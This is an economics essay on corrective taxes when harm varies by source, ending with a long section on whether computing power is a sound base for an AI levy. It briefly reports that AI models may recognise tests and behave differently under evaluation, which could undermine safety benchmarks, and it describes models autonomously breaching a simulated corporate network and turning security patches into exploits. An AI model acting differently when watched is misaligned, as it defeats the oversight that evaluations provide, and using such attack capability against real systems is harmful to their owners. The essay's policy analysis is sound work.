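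Albrecht prefers a broad consumption tax. *Source taxes versus end-of-chain taxes in General Equilibrium* (Gerlagh, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a tax at the end of the supply chain can have the same effect as a tax where the harm arises. This works only if firms track the harm embodied in each good and prices at every stage vary with that harm. An ordinary consumption tax does not vary with embodied harm, so it gives firms no reason to use less of a harmful input.

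The objection still largely applies to a tax on an input with many harmless uses, because in those uses the machine in the example really is harmless. Suppose that 5% of the computing that a levy discourages would have done harm of 100 per unit and the rest would have done none. The best rate is then 5 per unit, which achieves 5% of the gain from an ideal tax. If the authority instead charged 100, the full harm per unit from the dangerous uses, and each increase in the rate had the same effect on computing, the loss would be about 360 times the gain from the best rate.

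The case for a levy is weaker still if the other uses benefit third parties. Albrecht suggests that developers may learn from each other's training runs, and that cheaper computing may make possible inventions whose value its suppliers don't capture. If these benefits came to more than about 5.3 per unit across the other 95%, they would outweigh the harm, and even the smallest levy would do damage. Albrecht does not claim to know the size of the benefits and is sceptical of arguments from externalities in either direction. But an authority could easily miss a benefit of 5.3 per unit, because it is small beside a harm of 100.

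If officials could identify the harmless uses, exempting them would remove the waste. Albrecht expects requests to exempt medical AI, climate modelling and national security, and expects lobbyists to target each exemption.

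## When are differentiated rates worth their cost?

An exemption for harmless uses is the simplest kind of differentiated rate. Rates based on estimated harm require more information than a uniform rate and give taxpayers more to dispute. Whether they are worth the added expense depends on how much harm varies between sources and how much it would cost each source to reduce its harm.

### Shifting activity and cleaning it up

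Suppose four plants make the same product and emit 1, 2, 4 and 9 kilograms of a pollutant per unit. Each kilogram does $1 of harm. Each plant makes 120 units when untaxed and 5 fewer for every $1 added to its cost per unit. It can also cut its emissions by *a* kilograms per unit at a cost of ½a² dollars per unit.

| | No tax | Output tax of $4 a unit | Emissions tax of $1 a kilogram, if plants cannot abate | Emissions tax of $1 a kilogram, if they can |
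|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units made | 480 | 400 | 400 | 410 |
| Emissions (kg) | 1,920 | 1,600 | 1,410 | 1,040 |
| Gain over no tax | $0 | $160 | $255 | $457.50 |

The output tax equals the average harm, and every plant cuts back to 100 units. If the authority taxes emissions instead, the cleanest plant makes 115 units and the dirtiest 75. Total output is the same, but shifting production to cleaner plants adds $95 to the gain. Abatement adds another $202.50. Each plant removes 1 kilogram of emissions per unit, which costs it 50 cents and saves $1 of tax.

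The gain from shifting activity is ½ × r × Σ(h − h̄)², where r is each plant's response, h is its harm per unit and h̄ is the average harm per unit. This gain disappears if all plants are equally dirty, but the gain from abatement remains. With four identical plants emitting 4 kilograms a unit, switching to the emissions tax would still produce a gain of $202.50.

Like Europe's effluent charges, an output tax misses the abatement gain, because a plant that halves its emissions without cutting output owes as much as before. Fullerton and colleagues point out that the tax is cheap to run, since the authority measures emissions per unit of output once to set the rate and then only counts output. Remeasuring the industry's average every year would hardly strengthen the incentive to abate, because in an industry of 50 similar plants, a plant that cleaned up would reduce its own tax by only a fiftieth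 of the harm it avoided.

In Fullerton and colleagues' model, the advantage of the emissions tax depends heavily on how easily producers can replace emissions with other inputs, and much less on how readily consumers switch to other products. An output tax gives producers no incentive to cut emissions per unit of output, but the paper finds that this doesn't justify a lower rate. The best rate in the model is still the harm per unit of emissions times the emissions per unit of output, divided by the marginal cost of public funds. With the paper's illustrative figures, that is 0.3 × 0.5 / 1.25, or 12% of the product's price.

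Rates that vary with something the source cannot change, such as its location, shift activity between sources but don't reward abatement. Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides did nearly the reverse. The government returned the proceeds to the plants in proportion to the energy they produced, so a plant with average emissions per unit of energy paid nothing on balance. Energy prices rose little, but every plant could still save money by polluting less.

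### Taxing sugar instead of liquid

Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019) observe in *Should We Tax Sugar-Sweetened Beverages?* that taxes on sugary drinks have grown in popularity. Much of the argument for these taxes concerns harm that people do to their own health rather than external harm. The choice of tax base still matters in the same way, because the authority wants to reduce the amount of sugar people consume rather than the volume they drink.

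Philadelphia has taxed sweetened drinks at 1.5 cents a fluid ounce, or about 51 cents a litre, since 2017. The tax covers diet drinks too, so manufacturers can't lower their tax by cutting sugar. Britain's levy, which began in April 2018, exempts drinks with less than 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres. The original rates were 18 pence a litre from 5 grams and 24 pence from 8 grams. The government announced the levy two years in advance, which gave manufacturers time to change their recipes.

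Many manufacturers cut the sugar in their drinks to below the UK levy's threshold of 5 grams per 100 ml. Scarborough and colleagues (2020), in *PLOS Medicine*, tracked drinks on British supermarket websites and found that by February 2019 about 15% of those within the levy's scope were above the threshold, compared with the 49% that earlier trends implied. Pell and colleagues (2021) reported in the *BMJ* that a year after the levy began, households were buying about 10% less sugar in soft drinks but no less liquid. Nearly all of the reduction was therefore abatement (less sugar per litre), which a tax on volume cannot produce.

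Philadelphia's tax worked by reducing sales. Roberto and colleagues (2019) found in *JAMA* that the volume of taxed drinks sold at the city's chain stores fell by 51% in the first year, or 38% after accounting for higher sales just outside the city. Comparing this result with the national tax's doesn't show which tax did more good, since Philadelphia's rate was higher and a city is easier to leave than a country. Grummon and colleagues (2019) compared the two designs more directly for the United States, estimating in *Designing Better Sugary Drink Taxes* that taxing sugar content instead of volume would raise the health benefits and the overall economic gain by roughly 30%.

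### Different rates for different drinks

With alcohol, the harm from a portion depends mostly on who drinks it, and shops cannot charge by drinker. Griffith, O'Connell and Smith considered whether the type of drink could serve as a rough proxy for the drinker. In the version of their study published in 2019, they find that heavy drinkers in Britain choose systematically different products from light drinkers. Rates that vary by product therefore improve on a single rate per unit of alcohol, and the improvement grows as harm becomes more concentrated among heavy drinkers.

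In an invented example, light drinkers cause harm of 1 per portion and heavy drinkers cause harm of 11. A small rise in the price of beer leads light drinkers to give up 8 portions for every 2 that heavy drinkers give up. For spirits, light drinkers give up 4 portions for every 6 that heavy drinkers give up. If nobody switches between drinks, the best single rate is 5 per portion, and the best separate rates are 3 on beer and 7 on spirits. The single rate achieves 51% of the gain from an ideal tax on each drinker, and the separate rates achieve 59%.

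The improvement is modest because both groups buy both drinks. If a higher tax on spirits leads heavy drinkers to switch to beer, each extra portion of beer causes harm of 11 but is taxed at only 3, so the best rates move closer together.

### Are corrective taxes only for equal harms?

Evidence of this kind leads some scholars to doubt corrective taxes in general. Fleischer (2015), in *Curb Your Enthusiasm for Pigovian Taxes*, argues that they are likely to be the best form of regulation only when the harm hardly varies with its source, as with carbon dioxide, or when officials can easily observe the variation and sort it into categories, as with traffic congestion. Elsewhere, governments tend to adopt a uniform tax because they have limited information and enforcement powers, even though the harm varies. Fleischer believes that the usual focus on carbon has hidden this flaw, and that the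 flaw explains why many food taxes would do little for public health.

The argument is a good reason not to expect an ideal outcome from a uniform tax when harm per unit varies, but it doesn't follow that the tax is worse than no tax. The output tax on the four plants captures $160 of a possible $457.50, or 35%, even though the dirtiest plant does nine times as much harm per unit as the cleanest. Californian petrol taxes aimed at exhaust fumes would capture about 30%. A uniform tax does damage only if its rate is too high, it costs too much to run, or it drives people to something worse.

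A uniform tax can work poorly even when every plant does the same harm per unit. If all four plants emitted 4 kilograms a unit, the same output tax would capture only 44% of the possible gain, because it would still give them no reason to cut emissions per unit. Carbon taxes work well partly because a ton of carbon does the same harm everywhere, and partly because a tax on the fuel encourages nearly all the available abatement.

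Fleischer also claims that most "sin taxes" raise revenue without changing behavior, but the evidence on alcohol and soft drinks is against this. Even Britain's heaviest drinkers buy somewhat less alcohol when prices rise, and soft drink sales in Philadelphia fell sharply after the city taxed them. Where the users who cause the most harm respond weakly to price, a lower tax rate can still help.

Fleischer's case is stronger when the tax is compared with other kinds of regulation. A tax that is better than no policy may still do less good than a ban on indoor smoking or a limit on how much each buyer can purchase, because those rules restrain harmful conduct that a uniform tax barely affects.

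### When the estimates are wrong

Differentiated rates can do worse than a uniform rate if the authority misjudges which sources do the most harm. Suppose its estimate for each source is right on average but has a random error. If it sets each rate equal to its estimate, the expected loss is proportional to the variance of the errors. If it sets a uniform rate equal to the average harm, the loss is proportional to the variance of the true harms. Before counting abatement, differentiated rates therefore do better than a uniform rate only if the errors vary less than the harms do.

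For the four plants, the variance of harm per unit is 9.5. If the estimates have an error variance of 16, setting each rate equal to its estimate loses an expected $160, compared with $95 for the uniform tax. The authority can avoid this by moving each rate only part of the way from the average towards the estimate. The best fraction is

variance of harm / (variance of harm + variance of errors)

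which is 9.5 / 25.5, or 37%. The expected loss then falls to about $60. Poor estimates thus call for smaller differences between rates, and they justify a uniform rate only if the estimates contain no information or cost too much to obtain.

Many pollutants do more damage per ton in some places than in others, depending on how the wind carries them and who lives nearby, but American permit markets have usually charged every source the same price per ton. Fowlie and Muller (2013), in *Market-based Emissions Regulation When Damages Vary Across Sources*, estimated what would have happened if a major American trading programme had made the price vary with local damage. They expected a gain, but found that damage-based trading would have done worse than the existing uniform scheme, apparently because cutting pollution cost firms more than predicted.

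The failure came partly from using permits. Fowlie and Muller find that differentiated prices would have done better than differentiated permits. When abatement is unexpectedly expensive, a firm facing a tax can pay it and keep emitting, whereas a cap on total emissions forces somebody to make the cuts. Differentiated taxes are therefore safer than differentiated permits when regulators misjudge abatement costs, although they are still vulnerable to errors in estimating harm.

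Each separate tax also has its own running costs. *Why Have Separate Environmental Taxes?* (Fullerton 1996) describes American taxes that each paid into a fund for cleaning up a particular kind of pollution. The rates were typically below 1%, but every tax needed its own administration and gave firms another set of rules to follow. Different rates are worth this extra work only if they differ enough to change decisions.

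### Cut-offs

Authorities often sort sources into a few classes because this is simpler than using a continuous scale, but the jump in tax at each boundary distorts what producers do. Under the original British levy, a manufacturer that reduced a drink's sugar from 5.1 to 4.9 grams per 100 millilitres removed 2 grams per litre and saved 18 pence per litre in tax, or 9 pence per gram. Reducing it from 12 to 9 grams removed 30 grams per litre but did not lower the tax.

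The levy on a drink with 10 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres is about a quarter of a penny per gram. If a gram does roughly that much harm, a manufacturer at 5.1 grams would spend up to 18 pence a litre to get below the threshold, while preventing only half a penny of harm. Drinks tend to bunch just below such thresholds. In November 2025 the British government announced that it would lower the threshold to 4.5 grams from 2028, which gives manufacturers just below the old one a reason to reformulate again. A tax on each gram would have no thresholds for drinks to bunch below, and it would need only the sugar content already printed on the label.

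British beer duty has a similar step. Under the rates introduced in August 2023, duty on a pint can was about 18 pence at 3.4% alcohol and 42 pence at 3.5%. Several large brewers have since cut the strength of some beers to 3.4%. The step may do some good by reducing alcohol content, but the tax saving is far out of proportion to the reduction.

Germany cut its waste water charge by 75% for firms that met specified technology standards. Fullerton and colleagues point out that this made the charge resemble a tax on old technology more than a tax on pollution. Firms that met the standards had only a quarter of their original financial incentive to reduce pollution further.

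### Gaming and lobbying

If a product's tax class depends on a test, its producer can improve the test result without reducing the harm. For example, Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had fitted diesel cars with software that reduced emissions only during official tests. Cars that passed in the laboratory emitted many times the limit on the road.

A levy on AI developers could run into the same problem if it exempted models that pass a safety benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks. A developer could train a model on material that resembles the benchmark, or submit a more cautious version than the one it sells. The model may also behave differently when tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from ordinary use far better than chance.

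Whether the exemption helps depends on how many dangerous models pass the benchmark. Suppose 80% of AI activity does harm of 2 per unit, the other 20% does harm of 12, and all of it responds equally to price. A uniform levy at the average harm of 4 captures half of the possible gain. The table shows the share of the possible gain that the best rates capture if 90% of the safer activity passes.

| | No dangerous activity passes | Half of the dangerous activity passes |
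|---|---|---|
| Uniform rate | 50% (rate of 4) | 50% (rate of 4) |
| Exemption for those that pass | 73% (rate of 9.1 on the rest) | 32% (rate of 7.6 on the rest) |
| Reduced rate for those that pass | 82% (rates of 2 and 9.1) | 59% (rates of 3.2 and 7.6) |

Exempting models that pass the benchmark is worse than charging a uniform rate once more than about 28% of the dangerous activity passes. A discount is much safer. If the authority charges each class its average harm, the levy is no worse than a uniform one even when the benchmark is badly gamed, apart from the costs of running the test and trying to beat it. However, the authority needs to know how often dangerous models pass, and it must raise the lower rate as developers learn to game the benchmark.

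A full exemption also gives developers more reason to game the test. A developer that would otherwise owe $100 million would be willing to spend almost that much to pass, whether on real safety work or only on raising its score. After passing, it would have no tax reason to make the model any safer. Faivre and Cen warn that taxes shape behavior so strongly that careless design is risky, because firms may game the tax or exploit loopholes that lead to more harmful activity.

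Firms can also lobby for a lower-rate class instead of qualifying for one. By 1992, six OECD countries had some form of carbon tax, and Fullerton and colleagues report that most of them charged different sectors different rates and exempted some entirely. Countries may have had reasons for this, such as fear of losing factories to foreign competitors, but the rates did not reflect differences in harm, because every ton of carbon does the same harm. If half of the emissions are exempt and all sources respond equally, a carbon tax achieves only half of its possible gain. The power to vary rates can therefore reduce the gain from a tax when harm is equal, and a legislature that expects heavy lobbying may do better to commit to one rate.

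### Letting clean firms identify themselves

An authority that knows little about individual firms' emissions can give cleaner firms a reason to prove that they are cleaner. In *Adverse Selection as a Policy Instrument*, Hemous, Cicala and Olsen (2022) propose letting each firm pay for verified measurement of its emissions and then pay tax on them. Firms that don't choose this option pay a default output tax based on the average emissions of all unmeasured firms.

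Cleaner firms are the first to certify and leave the default rate, because it overcharges them. Average harm among the remaining firms then goes up, the default rate rises with it, and more firms find it worthwhile to certify. George Akerlof described a similar process in used-car markets in 1970, where good cars disappear because buyers will pay only the price of an average one. Here the authority uses the process to get firms to reveal how much harm they cause.

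Suppose certification costs each of the four plants $60 and plants can abate once they are paying by the kilogram.

| Round | Default tax per unit | Plants that certify |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 | Those emitting 1 and 2 kg |
| 2 | $6.50 | The one emitting 4 kg |
| 3 | $9 | None |

The dirtiest plant never certifies, because doing so would save it only $38. The default rate of $9 now matches its harm exactly, but gives it no reason to abate. After certification costs, the scheme gains $79 over the plain output tax. Requiring all four plants to install meters would gain only $57.50, because metering the dirtiest plant costs more than its abatement is worth.

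The authority needs only the total emissions and each plant's output. It subtracts the certified emissions from the total and divides the remainder by the uncertified plants' output to find their average emission rate. Hemous and colleagues show that the rounds lead steadily to a stable outcome if prices are fixed and if, as more firms certify, the emission rate of the next firm to certify keeps getting closer to the average of the firms dirtier than it.

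They also find that firms certify too much if certification is costly and the authority charges no fee. A firm counts its whole tax saving as a gain, but most of the saving is a transfer that pushes up the tax on others. If certification cost $100, the same three plants would still certify, and society would be about $41 worse off than with the plain output tax. Charging a certification fee on top of the cost of measurement can prevent this.

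Methane from oil and gas wells is a promising candidate for differentiated rates because 15% of American sites produce 70% of the emissions, according to a later presentation of the work by Cicala, Hémous and Olsen (2023). They estimated the effects of two taxes on wells drilled in 2019 in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico, valuing the harm at $1,500 per tonne of methane.

| | Output tax | Tax on measured emissions |
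|---|---|---|
| Fall in methane over the wells' lifetime | 4% | 54% |
| Fall in oil and gas production | 3% | 2% |
| Net gain before monitoring costs | $0.06 billion | $1.20 billion |

The output tax captures only about 5% of the gain from taxing emissions. The exact calculation gives a 54% fall in methane, while the 2022 paper's headline figure of 80% came from an approximation. The 95% interval for the gain from the emissions tax is wide, from $0.61 billion to $2.46 billion. Even so, the gain is very large compared with the cost of monitoring, which Cicala and colleagues put at roughly $1,000 a well for about 3,000 wells. They expect nearly all operators to certify, so the voluntary scheme would achieve almost as much as a compulsory one.

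Certification works less well when uncertified firms can sell somewhere else. One example in the same presentation is a charge that rich countries might levy on Brazilian steel. A border charge based on average emissions would gain $714 million a year over leaving Brazilian producers untaxed. Letting mills certify without a fee would lower the gain to $692 million, because cleaner mills would export while dirtier ones supplied the untaxed Brazilian market. With the best certification fee, the gain would be $866 million, out of a possible $1,212 million. The European Union's border charge on carbon has a similar structure, and its draft rules gave importers without verified figures a default equal to average emissions plus a mark-up.

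The scheme works only if someone can verify the harm from a single source and the authority knows the total. These measurements may not be available for AI. Instruments can measure methane over a whole oil field, but nothing equivalent measures the total expected harm from AI models. An authority could still set a high default rate and lower it for developers that prove they have taken particular precautions, as Sweden did when it refunded sulphur tax to firms that cleaned their exhaust gases. The authority would then have to set the default by judgement, and would overcharge safe developers that found the proof too expensive.

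### Pairing a tax with a subsidy

A government can sometimes tax a harm that it cannot observe by taxing everything and refunding the harmless part. With a bottle deposit, for example, the buyer pays 10 cents per bottle and gets it back on returning the empty, so only people who throw bottles away end up paying, and nobody has to catch them littering. Don Fullerton and Ann Wolverton extended the idea to other kinds of pollution in *Two Generalizations of a Deposit-Refund System* (2000). A tax on a firm's output combined with a subsidy for its clean inputs can have the same effect as a tax on the dirty input.

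Suppose a firm uses a clean input and a dirty one. The dirty input costs c per unit and does harm of d. The government takes a fraction θ of the firm's sales revenue and pays the same fraction of its spending on the clean input. The firm then keeps (1 − θ) of each dollar it earns and pays (1 − θ) of each dollar it spends on the clean input, so it has no reason to use that input differently. It still pays the full price of the dirty input, which now has to earn c / (1 − θ) in sales to be worth buying. This equals the full social cost, c + d, when

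θ = d / (c + d)

If each unit of the dirty input costs $10 and does $5 of harm, θ is one third. Suppose a firm sells $100 of goods, spends $70 on clean inputs and uses two units of the dirty one. It pays $33.33 in output tax and receives a $23.33 subsidy on its clean inputs. The $10 difference equals the harm it does. If the firm replaces some of the dirty input with clean inputs, its net payment falls, so the tax and subsidy together reward abatement in a way that an output tax alone cannot.

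The method moves the burden of proof to the firm, which has to show receipts for its clean inputs to collect the subsidy. It fails if firms can pass off dirty inputs as clean. The government must also subsidise every clean input, because firms will use too little of any it leaves out. The petrol tax and newer-car subsidy that Fullerton and West simulated are a less exact combination, because a car's age only partly predicts how dirty it is.

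A levy on AI developers' revenue could likewise come with a credit for safety spending. To match the effect of taxing the harm, the credit would have to cover all of a developer's harmless spending, including most of its ordinary engineering. A credit for safety work alone would still reward abatement, but only if officials could tell work that makes a model less dangerous from work that only makes it more reliable for customers. Developers would have a strong incentive to present reliability work as safety work.

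## Does computing power track the expected harm from AI?

A tax on computing power (or "compute") would not require officials to separate safety work from other engineering, because developers and data centres already measure how much compute they use. A uniform rate would charge everyone correctly only if each unit of compute did about the same harm whoever used it.

### Training, running and metering

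Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model. Run-time compute is the number used when the finished model answers users. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model) per token of training text, and running the model takes two per parameter per token processed. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, and handling a 750-token query takes about 7.5 × 10¹⁴.

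*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) uses nearly the same figure per query. It estimates that a company with 2.5 billion queries a day, as OpenAI had, needs around 10²⁷ operations a year to answer them, roughly what it takes to train a leading model. A levy on training alone could therefore miss about half of a large developer's computing.

A developer can calculate the number of operations from the model's design and the amount of data, or by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, their running time and the fraction of their capacity in use. A cloud company could check the second calculation against its billing records. Electricity is even easier to measure because utilities already meter it, but newer chips perform more operations per kilowatt-hour, and a meter can't separate AI from other computing. Faivre and Cen ask, for example, whether electricity that generates search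 results counts as AI use if the results later become training data.

A government could instead tax the chips. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) distinguish a tax on owning computing hardware, which is a tax on capital, from a tax on its use or output, which can be a tax on consumption. To raise revenue while people remain the main consumers, they prefer taxing use or output, with an exemption for business use. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), a shorter account of their work, they compare taxing compute to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

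The distinction between taxing ownership and taxing use matters for a corrective tax for a different reason. An annual charge per chip, like a tax on owning a car, affects how many chips developers buy but not what they do with them. A charge on use at least rises with activity. A corrective tax should not include the business exemption, however, because training is a business use.

### Who proposes compute taxes, and for what

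American politicians put forward several taxes on compute or close stand-ins for it in 2026. Most would fall on electricity or on data centres.

| Proposal | Tax base | Main use or aim |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia surtax, approved in June | Data-centre electricity, at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour | State revenue |
| Bill from Representative Andrea Salinas, August | Electricity in data centres above 1 megawatt, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Public land, housing, waste clean-up and infrastructure |
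| Proposal from Senator Elizabeth Warren, May | Data-centre energy use | Health care, jobs and education |
| Draft bill from Senator Ron Wyden, October | An excise on data-centre operators | Help for workers |

Wyden's draft would also end several tax breaks for data centres, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). An earlier white paper by Wyden (2026) justifies the tax by citing higher energy prices, drained resources and upheaval at work. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes Warren's plan alongside proposals to tax tokens. Outside Congress, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang wants a compute tax, and the economist Simon Johnson has called one a sensible way to slow automation, as Michel notes in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*. Some advocates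 would spend the revenue on a universal basic income, according to the Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer*.

Few of these proposals concern catastrophic harm. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists taxes on things ranging from chips to robotaxis. The aims given in the summary are to raise revenue, promote fairness, and address layoffs, speculative investment, concentrated power and the burdens data centres place on their neighbours. Bornstein and Bedi propose a cap-and-trade system for compute to cut emissions and make the industry more accessible to smaller companies.

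Opponents also argue mostly about jobs and tax revenue. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, estimates in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that at most 8% of jobs are at high risk of automation. It also calculates that labour's share of income would have to fall by 5 percentage points in a single year before tax revenue fell. If both figures are right, they weaken the case for a tax to protect jobs or revenue, but they are irrelevant to whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.

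Electricity may be a reasonable tax base for the harm that data centres do to their neighbours, but it covers much more than AI. Salinas's U.S. House bill, the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act* (2026), applies to any sufficiently large facility that mainly houses equipment to process, store or transmit digital information, including facilities used to stream films or keep bank records. *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals*, from Thomson Reuters, reports that Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours of taxed electricity.

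The rates are also too low to change much. If a chip and its cooling draw 1 kilowatt all year, Salinas's tax would cost the owner about $88 a year, while Bornstein and Bedi put the price of a leading chip at $30,000. Virginia's surtax would cost $96 a year, but the compromise that created it also kept the state's sales-tax exemption for data centres until 2035, according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites Its AI Data Center Tax Bargain* (2026). At the 6% sales tax charged in northern Virginia, the exemption saves the buyer of a $30,000 chip $1,800, or almost 19 years of the surtax.

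### Compute as a filter

The argument that compute indicates danger comes from work on regulation rather than taxation, and Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make it in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage. A developer can estimate the compute before training starts, when there is no model to test, and outsiders can check the figure. Compute is also expensive enough that rules based on it affect only a few companies. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that competing with the leading companies would take tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips.

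Heim and Koessler nevertheless call compute an imperfect proxy for risk. They recommend it as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, but would not use it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take.

Two laws use computing power in roughly this way. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the European Commission power to fine developers a year later. Developers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold or change the threshold itself.

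California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and places its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. The state's technology department must regularly review whether the definitions need updating. A 2023 US executive order required reporting above the same computing threshold until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

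Sara Hooker objected to such thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, because better data, training methods and run-time techniques let smaller models outperform larger ones. In Hooker's view, a fixed threshold would therefore miss dangerous models and catch harmless ones. If governments use thresholds at all, Hooker recommends updating them as the field changes and combining compute with other measures.

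A compute threshold works as a filter if most dangerous models are above it, because evaluators can clear the harmless ones afterwards. A tax on compute has no second stage of review, so it works well only if harm is roughly proportional to compute. Heim and Koessler could therefore be right about thresholds even if compute is a poor tax base.

### Why the link is loose

The training compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that it halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations would take about 3.5 × 10²⁵ a year later. If legislators exempted training below 10²⁶ operations, a developer could soon produce the same capability untaxed.

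More recent price data support the same conclusion. The UK government's AI Security Institute compared models' hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), performed about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Prices include profit margins and don't directly measure training compute, so the gap in compute could be much smaller than the factor of 45 in price.

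Developers can also obtain capability without paying for all of the compute behind it. In distillation, they train a small model on the outputs of a large one. The large model's training compute is not counted in the small one's total, and each use of the small model takes few operations.

Bornstein and Bedi note that American export controls on chips arguably pushed Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, towards more efficient methods. A compute levy would encourage the same response. This would reduce the harm if the harm is pressure on the electricity grid, because a model that needs half the operations uses less power. But if the harm comes from what the model can do, the developer pays less tax while the harm stays the same.

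Much of the computing is harmless, and the same computing can be harmless or dangerous depending on who asks for it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network without human help at a median cost of $168 a run. It succeeded in all 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start, so a real attack would probably be harder.

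Suppose, though, that such an attack did $1 million of damage to a real company. The attack would do almost $6,000 of harm per dollar of computing, while a customer who spent the same $168 on debugging software would do none. A levy that doubled the price of computing would add only $168 to the attacker's costs, which would deter hardly anyone who could profit from the attack. If one run in a million were an attack, and attackers responded to price as much as other users do, even the best levy on run-time compute would achieve only a millionth of the possible gain.

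Safeguards could make far more difference. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and warns that the results don't reflect how the models perform with safeguards on. A model does the same arithmetic per token whether its developer screens users carefully or not at all, so a compute levy doesn't reward screening. The levy may slightly penalise screening, because many safeguards are AI models that read conversations and use run-time compute. Safety testing uses compute too.

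Harm can also rise in steps that a charge proportional to compute does not match. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never solved Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. For this kind of attack, the right charge would jump from near zero to its full amount from one model generation to the next.

### Where the activity would go

The diversion test shows how much these weaknesses matter when people can respond to a levy by moving. If a developer moves a model to a foreign data centre and keeps the same safeguards, potential hacking victims are no safer. As with cross-border shopping, the best rate falls in proportion to diversion. The levy can even increase total harm if the business goes to a foreign rival whose models are more dangerous.

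Senator Mike Rounds fears that a tax would drive AI development to China. ITIF expects data centres to go to places such as Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates, and Albrecht, in Economic Forces, suggests Canada and the Gulf. ITIF cites companies that are already looking abroad because of local opposition to construction, but this doesn't show how they would respond to a tax. A charge of $88 a year on a $30,000 chip seems unlikely to make many of them move. Bornstein and Bedi think relocation would be a problem for a tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, which economists proposed in 2024 to reduce emissions. That tax would cost about $456 a year for the same chip.

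Lawmakers can define the tax base to limit this response. Salinas's bill taxes each data centre, so a company can avoid the tax by using one abroad. If the law instead taxed a developer on all the computing it used, wherever the servers were, moving them would not lower its tax. Developers could still lose business to foreign rivals, and officials would have to check records from other countries. Wyden's plan would cover even data centres in orbit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Top Democrat proposes excise tax on data centers, including in space*.

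Taxing only training would lead a company to divert computing power from training its models to running them. A developer can train a smaller model and then let it reason for longer on each task. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study that measured the hacking tasks models could handle by how long they would take a human. With no further training, raising GPT-5.3 Codex's run-time budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens increased the length of task it could handle from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours.

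If longer reasoning at run time fully restored the capability that a developer gave up in training, a tax on training compute would prevent no harm and would only make the developer use a more expensive method. Taxing training and run-time operations at the same rate removes the tax advantage of switching, but it does not make the two equally harmful, and it also taxes a great deal of ordinary use.

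Open-weight models are the hardest case because anyone can remove their safeguards. Suppose a unit of activity on a closed, well-guarded model causes harm of 2, and the same activity on an open model without safeguards causes harm of 6. A levy that falls only on the closed model increases total harm if more than a third of the activity it displaces moves to the open one. If 20% moves, the best rate for the levy is 2 − 0.2 × 6, or 0.8, which is less than half the harm the closed model causes per unit.

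The open alternatives are good enough that some diversion is likely. AISI found that the best ones it tested trailed closed models in hacking skill by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the average lag in general capability has been four months since January 2026. In October, its researchers showed that an open model, GLM 5.3, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

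A lag of several months still limits diversion for the most dangerous uses. Shen reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, scored 32.2% in a joint British and American study of hacking ability, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of half a year earlier. Users who need the newest capability therefore cannot simply switch, but others can still get last spring's capability, and models were already good at hacking by then.

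A compute levy charged at the data centre has one advantage over a tax on developers' sales, because it covers both open and closed models run there, even if an open model's developer is abroad and earns nothing from its use. The levy does not cover people who run models on their own machines or in other countries.

### Four stylised sources

An invented example shows how these problems affect the share of gain captured. The levy applies to all computing in large data centres, as Salinas's tax would. The example assumes that all sources respond equally to price, that nobody switches between sources, and that harm per unit of activity is fixed and net of any benefits to third parties. The proxy content is the compute used in one unit of activity, including a share of the compute used for training.

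| Source | Compute per unit (f) | Harm per unit (h) | Charge at the best rate |
|---|---|---|---|
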